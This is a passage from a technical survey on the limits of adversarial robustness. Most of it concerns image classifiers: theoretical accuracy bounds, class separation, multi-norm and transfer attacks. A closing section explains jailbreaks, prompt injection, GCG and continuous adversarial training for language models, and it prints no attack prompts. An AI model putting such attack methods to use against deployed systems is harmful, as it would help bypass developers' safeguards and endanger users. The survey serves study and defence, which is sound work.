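Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested the similarity directly. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained ImageNet networks gave different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two answers, with ten judging each picture. Each of the four networks tested agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted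 a person's answer about 86% of the time.

The average of 50% follows from the design, because a person who agrees with one network of the pair disagrees with the other. The finding is that no network did clearly better than the rest. A stronger result comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between two people. Among these 17, networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

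Reznik and colleagues do not count this as a failure of robustness, because their pictures lay outside the small neighbourhoods of natural images that adversarial training covers. A highly robust network and a person can make the same mistake about an altered horse within those neighbourhoods, but they may disagree about what a picture shows outside them.

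## Mathematical limits on any robust classifier

The predicted plateau near 90% applies to one training method, whereas a limit set by the task itself applies to every classifier. In simple cases, a short calculation gives this limit exactly.

Take two equally likely classes in which each input is a single number. Inputs from class A follow a bell curve centred at −1, and inputs from class B follow one centred at +1, both with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The curves overlap, so no rule is always right. The best rule answers B for positive numbers and A for negative ones. An attacker who can move each input by up to ε pushes it towards the other class, so an input from B stays on the right side only if it started above ε. The accuracy is therefore

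Φ(1 − ε),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Budget ε | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (no attacker) | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% |
| 1 | 50.0% |

No classifier can do better, because the attacker can always shift all of class A up by ε and all of class B down by ε. This leaves two bell curves centred at −(1 − ε) and 1 − ε, which the best rule separates with accuracy Φ(1 − ε). At ε = 1 the curves coincide, and the classifier can only guess.

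### Classes that overlap after an attack

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, extended this argument to any two equally likely classes. Suppose that a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differ by at most 2ε in every value. The attacker can turn both into the same picture halfway between them, and any classifier must then get one of the two wrong. Now pair every cat with a dog so that the attacker can merge as many pairs as possible. If C is the share of pairs that cannot be merged, then

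least possible error = (1 − C) / 2.

With ten cats, ten dogs and four pairs that the attacker can merge, C is 0.6 and any classifier misclassifies at least 20% of the pictures under attack. Optimal transport is the mathematics of finding the pairing that minimizes C, and it also covers continuous distributions such as the bell curves. A rule that reaches the limit always exists if rules may take any form and the designer knows the distribution.

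In Bhagoji and colleagues' two-class image tests, the lowest possible error under ℓ∞ attacks was almost always zero. It rose to 50% at a budget of 0.5, which lets the attacker turn every image grey.

With more than two classes, an attacker may be able to change three or more pictures into the same image. Take three equally likely pictures from different classes. If the attacker can make any two of them identical but not all three, a classifier that guesses between the two candidates at random is right half the time. If the attacker can make all three identical, a classifier that guesses among them is right a third of the time. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, recorded such conflicts for the whole CIFAR-10 training set and found that the lowest possible error was zero at ℓ2 budgets of 1 and 2. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has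 an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74, so the lowest possible error at 8/255 must also be zero on those 50,000 pictures.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extended the method to cross-entropy. A classifier judged on accuracy can get one of two merged pictures wrong and the other right, but one judged on cross-entropy has an infinite loss if it gives either label zero probability. If the two pictures are equally likely, its lowest possible loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, reached by giving each label a probability of one half. Where the attacker cannot merge any pictures, the lowest possible cross-entropy is also zero, so this bound does not explain the failures on CIFAR-10 either.

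### A Bayes-error bound of 67.49%

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, found a much lower limit for CIFAR-10. They put the highest possible certified accuracy at 67.49%, at a budget of only 2/255. They started from the Bayes error, which is the error of the best possible rule when there is no attacker (15.9% for the two bell curves), and calculated how much it grows when every input has to share its label with its whole neighbourhood.

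At 8/255, a budget four times as large, the top network on the April 2026 leaderboard kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. If 67.49% were a limit on robust accuracy, AutoAttack must have missed harmful changes as small as 2/255 on more than 6% of the test pictures. That is possible, but there are better reasons to doubt the limit:

- Zhang and Sun had to estimate the distribution of all pictures from a sample. Their method, kernel density estimation, places a cloud of probability around each known picture, and these clouds can overlap where real pictures do not.
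- They estimate a Bayes error of 3.1% to 5.2% for their two image datasets, but the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey misclassifies only 0.5% of the test images.
- For the two bell curves at ε = 0.5, their formula gives a limit of 68.4%, yet the simple rule above reaches 69.1%. The formula measures accuracy on a blurred version of the data, in which each input is spread evenly over its neighbourhood.

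The figure of 67.49% is therefore better read as a rough estimate than as a proven ceiling.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

For the two bell curves, the same rule is best with and without an attacker, but this changes when an input has both strong and weak features. Suppose one feature is centred at ±1.5 and a hundred others at ±0.2, all with a spread of 1, and the attacker can move every feature by 0.2. Bhagoji and colleagues' formula for bell curves in many dimensions then gives these results.

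| Rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker (uses all features) | 99.4% | 78.2% |
| Best with an attacker (uses only the strong feature) | 93.3% | 90.3% |

The weak features are very informative together, but the attacker can erase the difference between the classes in all of them at once. A developer has to give up about six points of clean accuracy to gain twelve points of robust accuracy.

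Tsipras and colleagues constructed a harsher case in 2018. Their strong feature differs from the correct label, say, 5% of the time, while their many weak features together are almost always right. The attacker can shift each weak feature by twice its average size, which makes the weak features look like those of the other class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must follow the weak features at least four times out of five on the 5% of inputs where they disagree with the strong one. After the attack, the two kinds of feature disagree on 95% of inputs, and the strong one is right. The classifier still follows the strong feature at most one time in five, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

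These examples prove only that a conflict can exist. Two papers from late 2026 examine how general it is. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds how far the decision boundary of the best robust classifier can lie from that of the best ordinary one. The distance is at most of order ε if the ordinary boundary is regular enough, and at most of order √ε otherwise. A sufficiently flexible classifier therefore gives up little geometric accuracy when the perturbation budget ε is small.

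*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) considers learning from a limited number of examples and proves that, for a certain range of attack budgets, no learning method can improve at the best possible rate on both clean and attacked inputs across a family of problems. The two results are compatible because a good compromise may exist but be slow to learn. Neither result gives a figure for CIFAR-10.

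### Concentration of measure

Several papers from 2018 and 2019 instead used the geometry of high-dimensional spaces to argue that adversarial examples are inevitable. They relied on a property called concentration of measure. Suppose each input has 3,072 values, drawn independently from a standard bell curve, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. A typical input lies about 55 units from the centre, and at least 99% of inputs lie within 4.65 units of the region where the classifier errs, whatever that region's shape. A change about a twelfth as long as the input is therefore nearly always enough to cause an error.

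Real pictures do not follow such a distribution, so their concentration has to be estimated from samples. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) did this and concluded that concentration was not the only reason for the weakness of existing classifiers. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found that, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a classifier with a given small clean error could have an error under attack as low as 6.3%, compared with 18.1% from an earlier method. Concentration alone would therefore allow a robust accuracy of at least 93.7%.

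That figure may be too generous. The classifier behind it is built from the correct answers, and nobody knows whether one like it can be learned. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also objects that the calculation ignores labels. The calculation lets the classifier's errors fall wherever they favor robustness, even among pictures whose class is obvious, but real classifiers' errors don't fall that way.

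### Classes lie far apart in the datasets

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) is the strongest reply to claims that failure is inevitable. The paper reports the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels. An attacker can perturb two images into the same input only if they are at most 2ε apart.

| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
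|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images from the last two datasets. MNIST would pass even at the larger perturbation budget of 0.3 that most attacks on it use.

Yang and colleagues then proved that when classes are separated, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust by measuring the distance from the input to each class and choosing the nearest. On CIFAR-10, an image altered by 0.031 is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so this rule still classifies it correctly. They concluded that image classification does not inherently require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

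They also argue that the example of Tsipras and colleagues does not apply to images, because it needs a perturbation budget far larger, relative to the separation between classes, than the usual one. This part of the reply is weaker, because the example depends on the average difference between the classes in each weak feature, which can be tiny even when every pair of images is far apart.

Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their measurements do not establish separation across the whole distribution. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images came within 0.062 of a training image from another class, so the share of new images that would is probably below about 0.03%. But this estimate covers only closeness to the 50,000 training images, not to every possible image of another class. In the human study, a horse became a dog within 8/255, which suggests that some classes come closer to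 each other than the sampled images do.

### A perfect rule that cannot be learned

The nearest-class rule is also hard to use in practice, because it needs the distance to every possible picture of a class and a developer has only the training images. A new picture of a cat may well be nearer to a training picture of a dog than to any of a cat. The proof would also hold for widely separated pictures with random labels, where there is nothing to learn.

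Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a problem in which this gap is as wide as possible. For 50,000 training examples, their construction gives each input 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to each of the 4,194,304 combinations. The sign of the last feature also gives the label, but this feature is so small that an attacker can erase it.

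An ordinary classifier can be right every time by reading only the last feature. The table itself is a perfect robust classifier, but the training examples reveal at most 1.2% of its entries, and a learner can only guess the rest. No learning method exceeds 50.6% robust accuracy averaged over all possible tables, even though the classes are well separated.

Prach and Lampert proved that enough data always makes it possible to learn a robust classifier if one exists, but their guarantee requires far more data than anyone could collect. For inputs with 3,072 values and a margin of 0.1, it requires 37 × 10^3,072 examples.

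Real images are less arbitrary than a random table but share some of its features. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 pictures into components, ordered by how much the pictures vary along each one. Removing the first 512 components left only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network reached about 85% accuracy. Such faint patterns are of little use to a robust classifier. When they kept the first 16 components and the faint ones but removed those in between, an ordinary network reached 86% and a robust one only 35%, at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255.

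A less extreme theorem came from Schmidt and colleagues in 2018. They studied two bell-curve classes in d dimensions for which a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. Learning one that is robust to ℓ∞ changes takes a number of examples of at least the order of

ε²√d / log d.

An estimated classifier has small errors in all its weights. These errors mostly cancel out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit them all at once.

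Measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. Under a ten-step PGD attack, one network that Yang and colleagues trained adversarially had 93.45% accuracy on its training images and 43.51% on the test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed such gaps between training and test accuracy and raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network from 48.58% to 52.32%. Prach and Lampert found that doubling the number of training images added about five points of certified accuracy.

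### Network size

Robustness may also require larger networks. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that fitting data smoothly, so that small changes to the input have small effects, takes about d times as many weights as merely fitting it, where d is the number of input values. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so fitting it smoothly takes on the order of 50,000 × 3,072, or 154 million, weights. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues has 366 million weights, but it trained on 500 million images, for which the same calculation gives about 1.5 trillion.

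These products are only a guide, since the law gives the rate at which the requirement grows, not its exact size. The law applies to networks that fit noisy labels more closely than the noise justifies, and it assumes isoperimetry, a form of the concentration described above. *The Price of Robustness* (2026), a paper on the size of stable classifiers, explains that this assumption gives a much stronger bound for smooth functions in high dimensions than general-purpose inequalities do. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and proves only a weaker requirement, for which a number of weights proportional to the number of examples may be enough.

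Network size does not seem to be the main obstacle to fitting CIFAR-10's training set robustly. Prach and Lampert trained a network that fitted almost all of it with certificates for ℓ2 changes of size 1, but the network did much worse on test images. Standard adversarial training can still fail to fit its training data at large perturbation budgets. On three CIFAR-10 classes, Dai and colleagues could not get a TRADES network's error much below 60% at an ℓ2 budget where near-zero error was possible.

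### How much of the shortfall is unavoidable?

| Basis of the limit | Budget | Highest possible robust accuracy | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pictures, Dai and colleagues | ℓ2 of 2, which includes ℓ∞ 8/255 | 100% | CIFAR-10 training images |
| Separation, Yang and colleagues | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 100% | CIFAR-10 training and test images |
| Concentration, 2021 estimate | ℓ∞ 8/255 | at least 93.7% | Estimated distribution |
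| Bayes error, Zhang and Sun | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 67.49% | Estimated distribution |

Under attacks at 8/255, the top network on the April 2026 leaderboard has an accuracy of 73.71%, and the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues has 74.97%. The leaderboard network is 26.3 points short of a perfect score. By the 2021 estimate, concentration accounts for at most 6.3 of those points. In the human study, 7.27% of the test set's pictures no longer matched their labels. Even if all of them counted as unavoidable failures, 19 points of the gap would remain.

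No sound proof rules out a classifier that gains those 19 points. The best-supported explanation for the shortfall is a lack of training data, given the gap between accuracy on training and test images and the large gains from adding synthetic images. But the theorems about how much data robustness requires apply to artificial distributions, and none gives the number of images CIFAR-10 would need.

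## Other perturbations, larger budgets and attackers with less access

Most of the CIFAR-10 figures so far are for an attacker who knows the weights and can change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The figures are very different if the attacker has a larger budget, uses another kind of perturbation or has less information.

### One network at several budgets

Liu and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained only against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, at that budget and others. The table gives the results of SDM, their staged gradient attack. The success rate is the share of all test images that the network gets wrong after the attack.

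| Budget | SDM's success rate | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 33.21% | 66.79% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 58.79% | 41.21% |
| ℓ∞ 12/255 | 80.16% | 19.84% |
| ℓ∞ 16/255 | 92.63% | 7.37% |
| ℓ∞ 24/255 | 99.46% | 0.54% |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 38.17% | 61.83% |
| ℓ2 1.0 | 72.64% | 27.36% |
| ℓ2 1.5 | 92.59% | 7.41% |

Between 4/255 and 16/255, each additional 1/255 of perturbation lowers the network's accuracy under attack by about five points, so a robustness figure means little without its budget. Some of the failures at the largest budgets may not be real errors, since a perturbation of 8/255 can already change what a few CIFAR-10 images depict.

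The ℓ2 rows show that some protection carries over to another norm. An ℓ2 change of size 8/255 cannot move any single value by more than 8/255, so robustness to the ℓ∞ budget guarantees robustness to ℓ2 changes of that size. The network keeps nearly 62% accuracy even at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is about 16 times as large. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) also found in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* that adversarially trained networks kept some robustness under threat models they had not trained for.

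At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, little of that protection remains. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74, so the ℓ2 budget allows no more total change. But an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change on the input values that matter most, and training did not include such changes.

The budget can also change which of two defences looks better. Dong and colleagues compared 16 networks and found that their ranking depended on the budget and the number of attack steps. They therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the budget instead of reporting accuracy at a single budget.

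### Few pixels instead of many

Mądry and colleagues described their networks as robust to "a wide range of adversarial attacks". These attacks used many search methods, but the main tests used only one kind of perturbation. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the Mądry group's MNIST network with three kinds and compared it with an ordinary network and two classifiers of their own. These two classifiers learn a separate image generator for each digit and choose the digit whose generator best reproduces the picture.

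| MNIST network | Unaltered | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ2 1.5 | Any 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| One generator per digit | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| The same, with pixels rounded to black or white | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

If the attacker may change 12 pixels by any amount, the adversarially trained network does worse than the ordinary one. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half of the pictures, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

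One explanation is that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding each one undoes most changes smaller than 0.5. Rounding alone gave an ordinary network 64% accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. A network that has learned to do something similar will ignore a slight change to every pixel but not a pixel that flips from black to white. Two such flips have an ℓ2 size of only 1.41, while changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 has an ℓ2 size of 8.4.

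Gradient attacks had understated how vulnerable the network of Mądry and colleagues was to ℓ2 perturbations. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the best gradient attack left it with 88% accuracy, while the Boundary Attack left it with 37%. The Boundary Attack uses only the network's predictions and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. As Schott and colleagues acknowledge, the figures for the generator-based classifiers may also be too high, because their design prevents attackers from computing exact gradients.

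Comparing the two at 0.3 also favours the network that trained at 0.3. It beats the rounded generator classifier by 11 points there, but does worse than it at 0.35.

*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) drops the ℓ∞ limit. Its attack instead keeps the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and the ℓ2 norm small. Sharma and Chen crafted adversarial images on three ordinary networks, without using the target's weights, and fooled the target on 99.6% of 1,000 test images. PGD needed a budget of 0.8 per pixel and almost five times as much total change to do as well. Sharma and Chen consider their images barely distorted but did not test this on people. Many of the images change some pixel by nearly the full range, so they do not refute a claim of robustness to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

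Training with a larger budget did not solve the problem. Sharma and Chen retrained the MNIST network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. At 0.3 it reached 91.14% accuracy under PGD. At 0.4 its accuracy fell to 11.35% on both clean and attacked pictures, the score it would get by calling every picture a one. This failure comes from the training recipe rather than a limit of the task, since another network has a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4.

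### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) traced the problem to the features a network uses. They started from an example by Tsipras and colleagues with one strong feature and many weak ones. For instance, the strong feature might be +1 or −1 and match the label 95% of the time, while each of 10,000 weak features is centred at +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares three rules under two attacks.

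| Rule | ℓ∞ changes up to 0.04 | ℓ1 changes up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the strong feature | 95% | 0% |
| Add up the weak features | 2.3% | 97.6% |
| Always give the same answer | 50% | 50% |

The ℓ∞ attacker can move every weak feature by twice its average, which reverses the sign of their sum, but can barely change the strong feature. The ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget to flip the strong feature. The same budget spread over the weak features would move their sum by only 2, and that sum is typically 200. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier, however complicated, can have an average accuracy above 50% across these two attacks, because robustness to one requires the features that the other can control.

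They proved a similar result for rotations and small shifts. Here the features form a grid, and the attacker can move the strong feature to another position. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions. A classifier that ignores these positions withstands the shift but must rely on the weak features, which an ℓ∞ attacker controls. As the number of positions grows, the best possible average approaches 50%.

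Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that their theorems apply to real images, which are far more complex than the data the theorems assume. They found a milder conflict in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where networks trained against several kinds of perturbation usually had 5 to 10 percentage points more error than networks trained against one kind each.

### Training against several attacks

A developer can train against several attacks in two simple ways. Both run every attack on each picture, then train either on the most damaging result or on all the results. Both multiply the computation needed for the attack step, which is already the most computationally demanding part of adversarial training.

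Training against several kinds of perturbation can also lower clean accuracy. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tests two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. The one trained against ℓ1 perturbations has 87.06% clean accuracy, and the one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together has 81.74%. Their training methods differed in other ways, so the extra norms may not explain the whole gap.

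A network trained on MNIST against all three norms seemed to resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes when tested with gradient attacks, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%. Tramèr and Boneh concluded that adversarial training with strong gradient attacks can itself cause gradient masking. Developers who train against several norms therefore need gradient-free tests even if they have added nothing unusual to the network.

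A claim of robustness to several kinds of perturbation needs a stricter measure than average accuracy. Union accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in a set. *S2O* (2026) notes that it cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single norm. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues has accuracies of 88%, 35% and 0% under three norms, so its union accuracy is 0%, although the average is 41%.

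High union accuracy does not guarantee robustness to an attacker who combines two kinds of change in one image, for instance by using half the pixel-change budget and half the allowed rotation. Tramèr and Boneh proved that combining two ℓp norms in this way does not help the attacker against linear classifiers, and their results on CIFAR-10 networks were consistent with this. Combining ℓ∞ changes with rotations does make the attack stronger, both in their theory and on trained networks.

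### A benchmark with 180 attacks

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Besides attacks bounded by the three norms, these include colour shifts, small displacements of pixels, elastic distortions and changes to an image's JPEG compression. Some attacks are harder to defend against than others, so the benchmark divides a network's accuracy under each attack by that of a small network trained against exactly that attack. A score of 100 means the two networks do equally well.

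The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30. In the worst case, every network was less accurate than random guessing, which is right 10% of the time. Attacks that displace pixels were the hardest, and no network averaged more than 38.48 against elastic distortions.

The worst case is a harsh standard here because it includes the strongest settings and no network had trained on all nine attacks. A low score does not necessarily mean the attack is impossible to resist, since the small specialised network resists it much better.

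Measures that help against a single known attack helped less against a range of attacks. In a separate experiment, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues trained networks against changes limited by a distance meant to match human perception. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average score but hardly changed the worst-case score. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because of elastic distortions. Larger networks often did worse than smaller ones, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the kind of attack used in training. The rise from 44% to 74% on the RobustBench leaderboard therefore may not mean similar progress against attacks not used in training.

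Developers can update a network when a new attack appears, but training only on the new attack erodes robustness to the old ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, proved that the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the network's scores. They therefore penalized that movement, both in the first round of training and in each update. On a sequence of attacks that included ℓ2 changes, pixel displacements and colour shifts, the penalty raised union accuracy by 5.48 points. Developers still need to know the new attack before they can train the network against it.

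### Attackers without the weights

Measured robust accuracy is higher when the attacker can't access the weights. In the two public contests run by Mądry and colleagues, while the weights were secret, entrants had to rely on adversarial examples transferred from other networks.

| Network | Best transfer attack | First white-box results | Best white-box attack listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.39% | 47.04% (December 2017) | 44.71% (August 2018) |
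| MNIST | 92.76% | 89.62% (November 2017) | 88.00% (August 2021) |

The gap between the first and last columns overstates the value of secrecy because white-box attackers had more time. The middle column gives a fairer comparison, with gaps of about 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on MNIST.

An attack's success depends heavily on the network used to craft the images. On CIFAR-10, FGSM images crafted on an ordinary copy of the target network lowered its accuracy only from 87.14% to 85.23%, while those crafted on an adversarially trained copy lowered it to 67.25%. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues report that PGD images from an ordinary copy were slightly more effective, leaving 96.81% accuracy compared with 97.79% for those from an adversarially trained copy. Attacking three adversarially trained copies together was more effective than using either single copy and left 93.54%.

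In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied transfer on a much larger scale, with nine attacks and 181 networks. Their defended networks come from RobustBench. The table gives the average error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under VNI-FGSM, a multi-step relative of FGSM designed to transfer between networks.

| Pictures crafted on | Error of ordinary targets | Error of defended targets |
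|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.98% | 12.28% |
| An ordinary network | 85.55% | 15.68% |
| A defended network | 29.82% | 29.47% |

The most that any of the nine attacks lowered the accuracy of defended targets was 4.61 points with ordinary networks as the source and 17.19 points with a defended source. Earlier benchmarks had used only ordinary sources, which made defended networks look much safer than they were. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, using a defended source raised the largest loss from 3.67 to 8.15 points.

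Transfer attacks still reduce accuracy less than direct attacks. In Bunzel's survey of 98 CIFAR-10 networks from the same leaderboard, average accuracy under white-box AutoAttack was 34 points below average clean accuracy, about twice the largest transfer loss. The two sets of networks overlap but are not identical.

Fenaux and colleagues then asked whether a company should hide that it has defended its network. They modelled this as a game in which the attacker picks a source network and the company picks a target. An attacker who knows whether the target is defended can choose a source to match. When the attacker could choose freely among the nine attacks, hiding the choice of target gained the company nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. This is evidence that disclosure can do harm, but far less than the 12.6 points an attacker gains against defended CIFAR-10 networks by crafting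 images on a defended network instead of an ordinary one.

### Do real attackers work this way?

Some researchers doubt that we can learn much about real threats from white-box tests with tiny changes. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that real attackers seldom need changes too small to notice. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Fenaux and colleagues call white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, because companies guard their weights closely. They also point out that a company can slow down query attacks by limiting the number of requests. They consider transfer the most realistic threat, since the attacker needs no access to the target before the one real attempt.

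The usual reply about access is that keeping weights secret is a fragile defence. Many networks have public weights, including the RobustBench networks that Fenaux and colleagues used. Secret weights can also leak. The weights of Meta's language model LLaMA appeared on file-sharing sites in March 2023, about a week after the company started giving them to approved researchers. An attacker without the weights can train a copy on public data, or on the target's outputs, as Papernot and colleagues did against MetaMind's classifier. The attacker then has white-box access to the copy, so progress in white-box attacks can help them too.

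This reply does not answer the objection about tiny changes. A low score is still a bad sign for more realistic attacks, as Carlini and colleagues argue, but a company can learn much less from a high score, because an attacker who can use a sticker, a rotation or a different photograph has no reason to stay within 8/255. Robustness in one norm may predict little about robustness to other changes, as with the MNIST network that kept 88% accuracy in one norm but had none when an attacker could change 12 pixels.

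### What a white-box figure predicts for a deployed system

A careful white-box test estimates how much damage attackers could do if they had the weights, used current methods and had to stay within the tested budget. Attackers without the weights will usually do less damage.

White-box results may not predict which of two defences will better resist an attacker who can only send queries. Dong and colleagues found that randomized defences generally did better against such attackers, although a white-box attacker can average away much of the randomness. A company that can keep its weights secret and limit queries might therefore prefer a different defence from the one that ranks highest in white-box tests.

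Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how often anyone will attack or which pictures they will choose. It is an average over test images, while many attackers can pick their own. The top network on the April 2026 leaderboard kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. If an attacker has ten unrelated pictures similar to the test images and needs only one wrong answer, the chance that the network classifies all ten correctly under attack is 0.7371^10, or about 5%.

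## Language models and Go programs trained against attacks

Developers also train language models and game-playing programs against attacks. As with image classifiers, an input that makes one of these systems fail proves that it has a weakness, so part of the upper-bound argument applies. But text has no agreed perturbation budget and often no exact test of whether an attack succeeded, and white-box attacks on language models are much less effective than PGD is on images.

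### Bounds without a budget

Research on language models concentrates on two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker succeeds.

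*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as

robustness = 1 − (highest risk under any admissible attack).

Any admissible attack therefore gives an upper bound on robustness. If the attack succeeds in 96% of cases, robustness is at most 4%. As with images, an attack is admissible only if the input is within the rules, the failure is real, and the attacked model is the one the claim is about.

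Image researchers limit the size of a change so that the correct label stays the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that this reason doesn't apply to jailbreaks, since the model should never give the harmful answer, whatever the prompt. Most studies therefore let the attacker write almost anything, but researchers then lose the common scale that limits such as 4/255 and 8/255 provide for images.

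Success is harder to establish because "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge the answers. If the judge counts a harmless answer as a successful attack, the supposed upper bound on robustness can fall below the true value. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checked a prompt-injection test that looks for a particular word in the model's answer. The test wrongly counted 67 of 1,024 answers as successes, often because the word was part of a longer one. A stricter rule, which required nine verdicts from three judge models to agree, matched the human labels every time. Some tests need no judge. For example, AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model works with simulated email, chat and travel tools, checks whether the model made the tool call the attacker wanted.

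Companies also update their models without notice, so a failure found one month may not apply to the model that customers use the next.

### Training on text, token vectors and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Its layers turn these vectors into more vectors, called activations, and finally into probabilities for the next token. Attacks used in adversarial training can change the text, the token vectors or the activations.

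Attacking the text is slow because tokens cannot change by small amounts, so a gradient shows only roughly which token to replace. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that GCG, a widely used white-box attack, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to optimise 20 tokens. One attack therefore takes 256,000 queries, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues used ten PGD steps per training image.

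Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attacked the token vectors instead, which is orders of magnitude faster because vectors can change smoothly. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use this loss in their version of the method, called CAT:

L = log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ)

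Here x stands for the token vectors of a harmful request, δ for the change to them, y for the harmful answer and r for a refusal. The attacker chooses δ to raise L, and the trainer adjusts the weights to lower L. A separate term keeps the model's ordinary answers close to what they were. Hu and colleagues limit the number of attack steps but not the size of δ.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the activations in a similar way. MixAT adds some text attacks to the vector attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT takes about as long as CAT.

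Xhonneux and Günnemann found that robustness to altered vectors can carry over to text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It proves an upper limit on the error of a simplified model that learns linear regression when the original inputs are attacked. This limit falls as training allows larger changes to the vectors.

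### Attacks that match no possible text

An attack that alters token vectors directly can succeed with a vector that no text produces. For example, a hypothetical model might have three tokens, with vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and give a harmful answer whenever the product of a vector's two coordinates exceeds 0.2. An attacker who can alter the vectors can get a harmful answer by using (0.5, 0.5), where the product is 0.25. But the product is zero for all three tokens, so no one can cause the failure by typing any of them.

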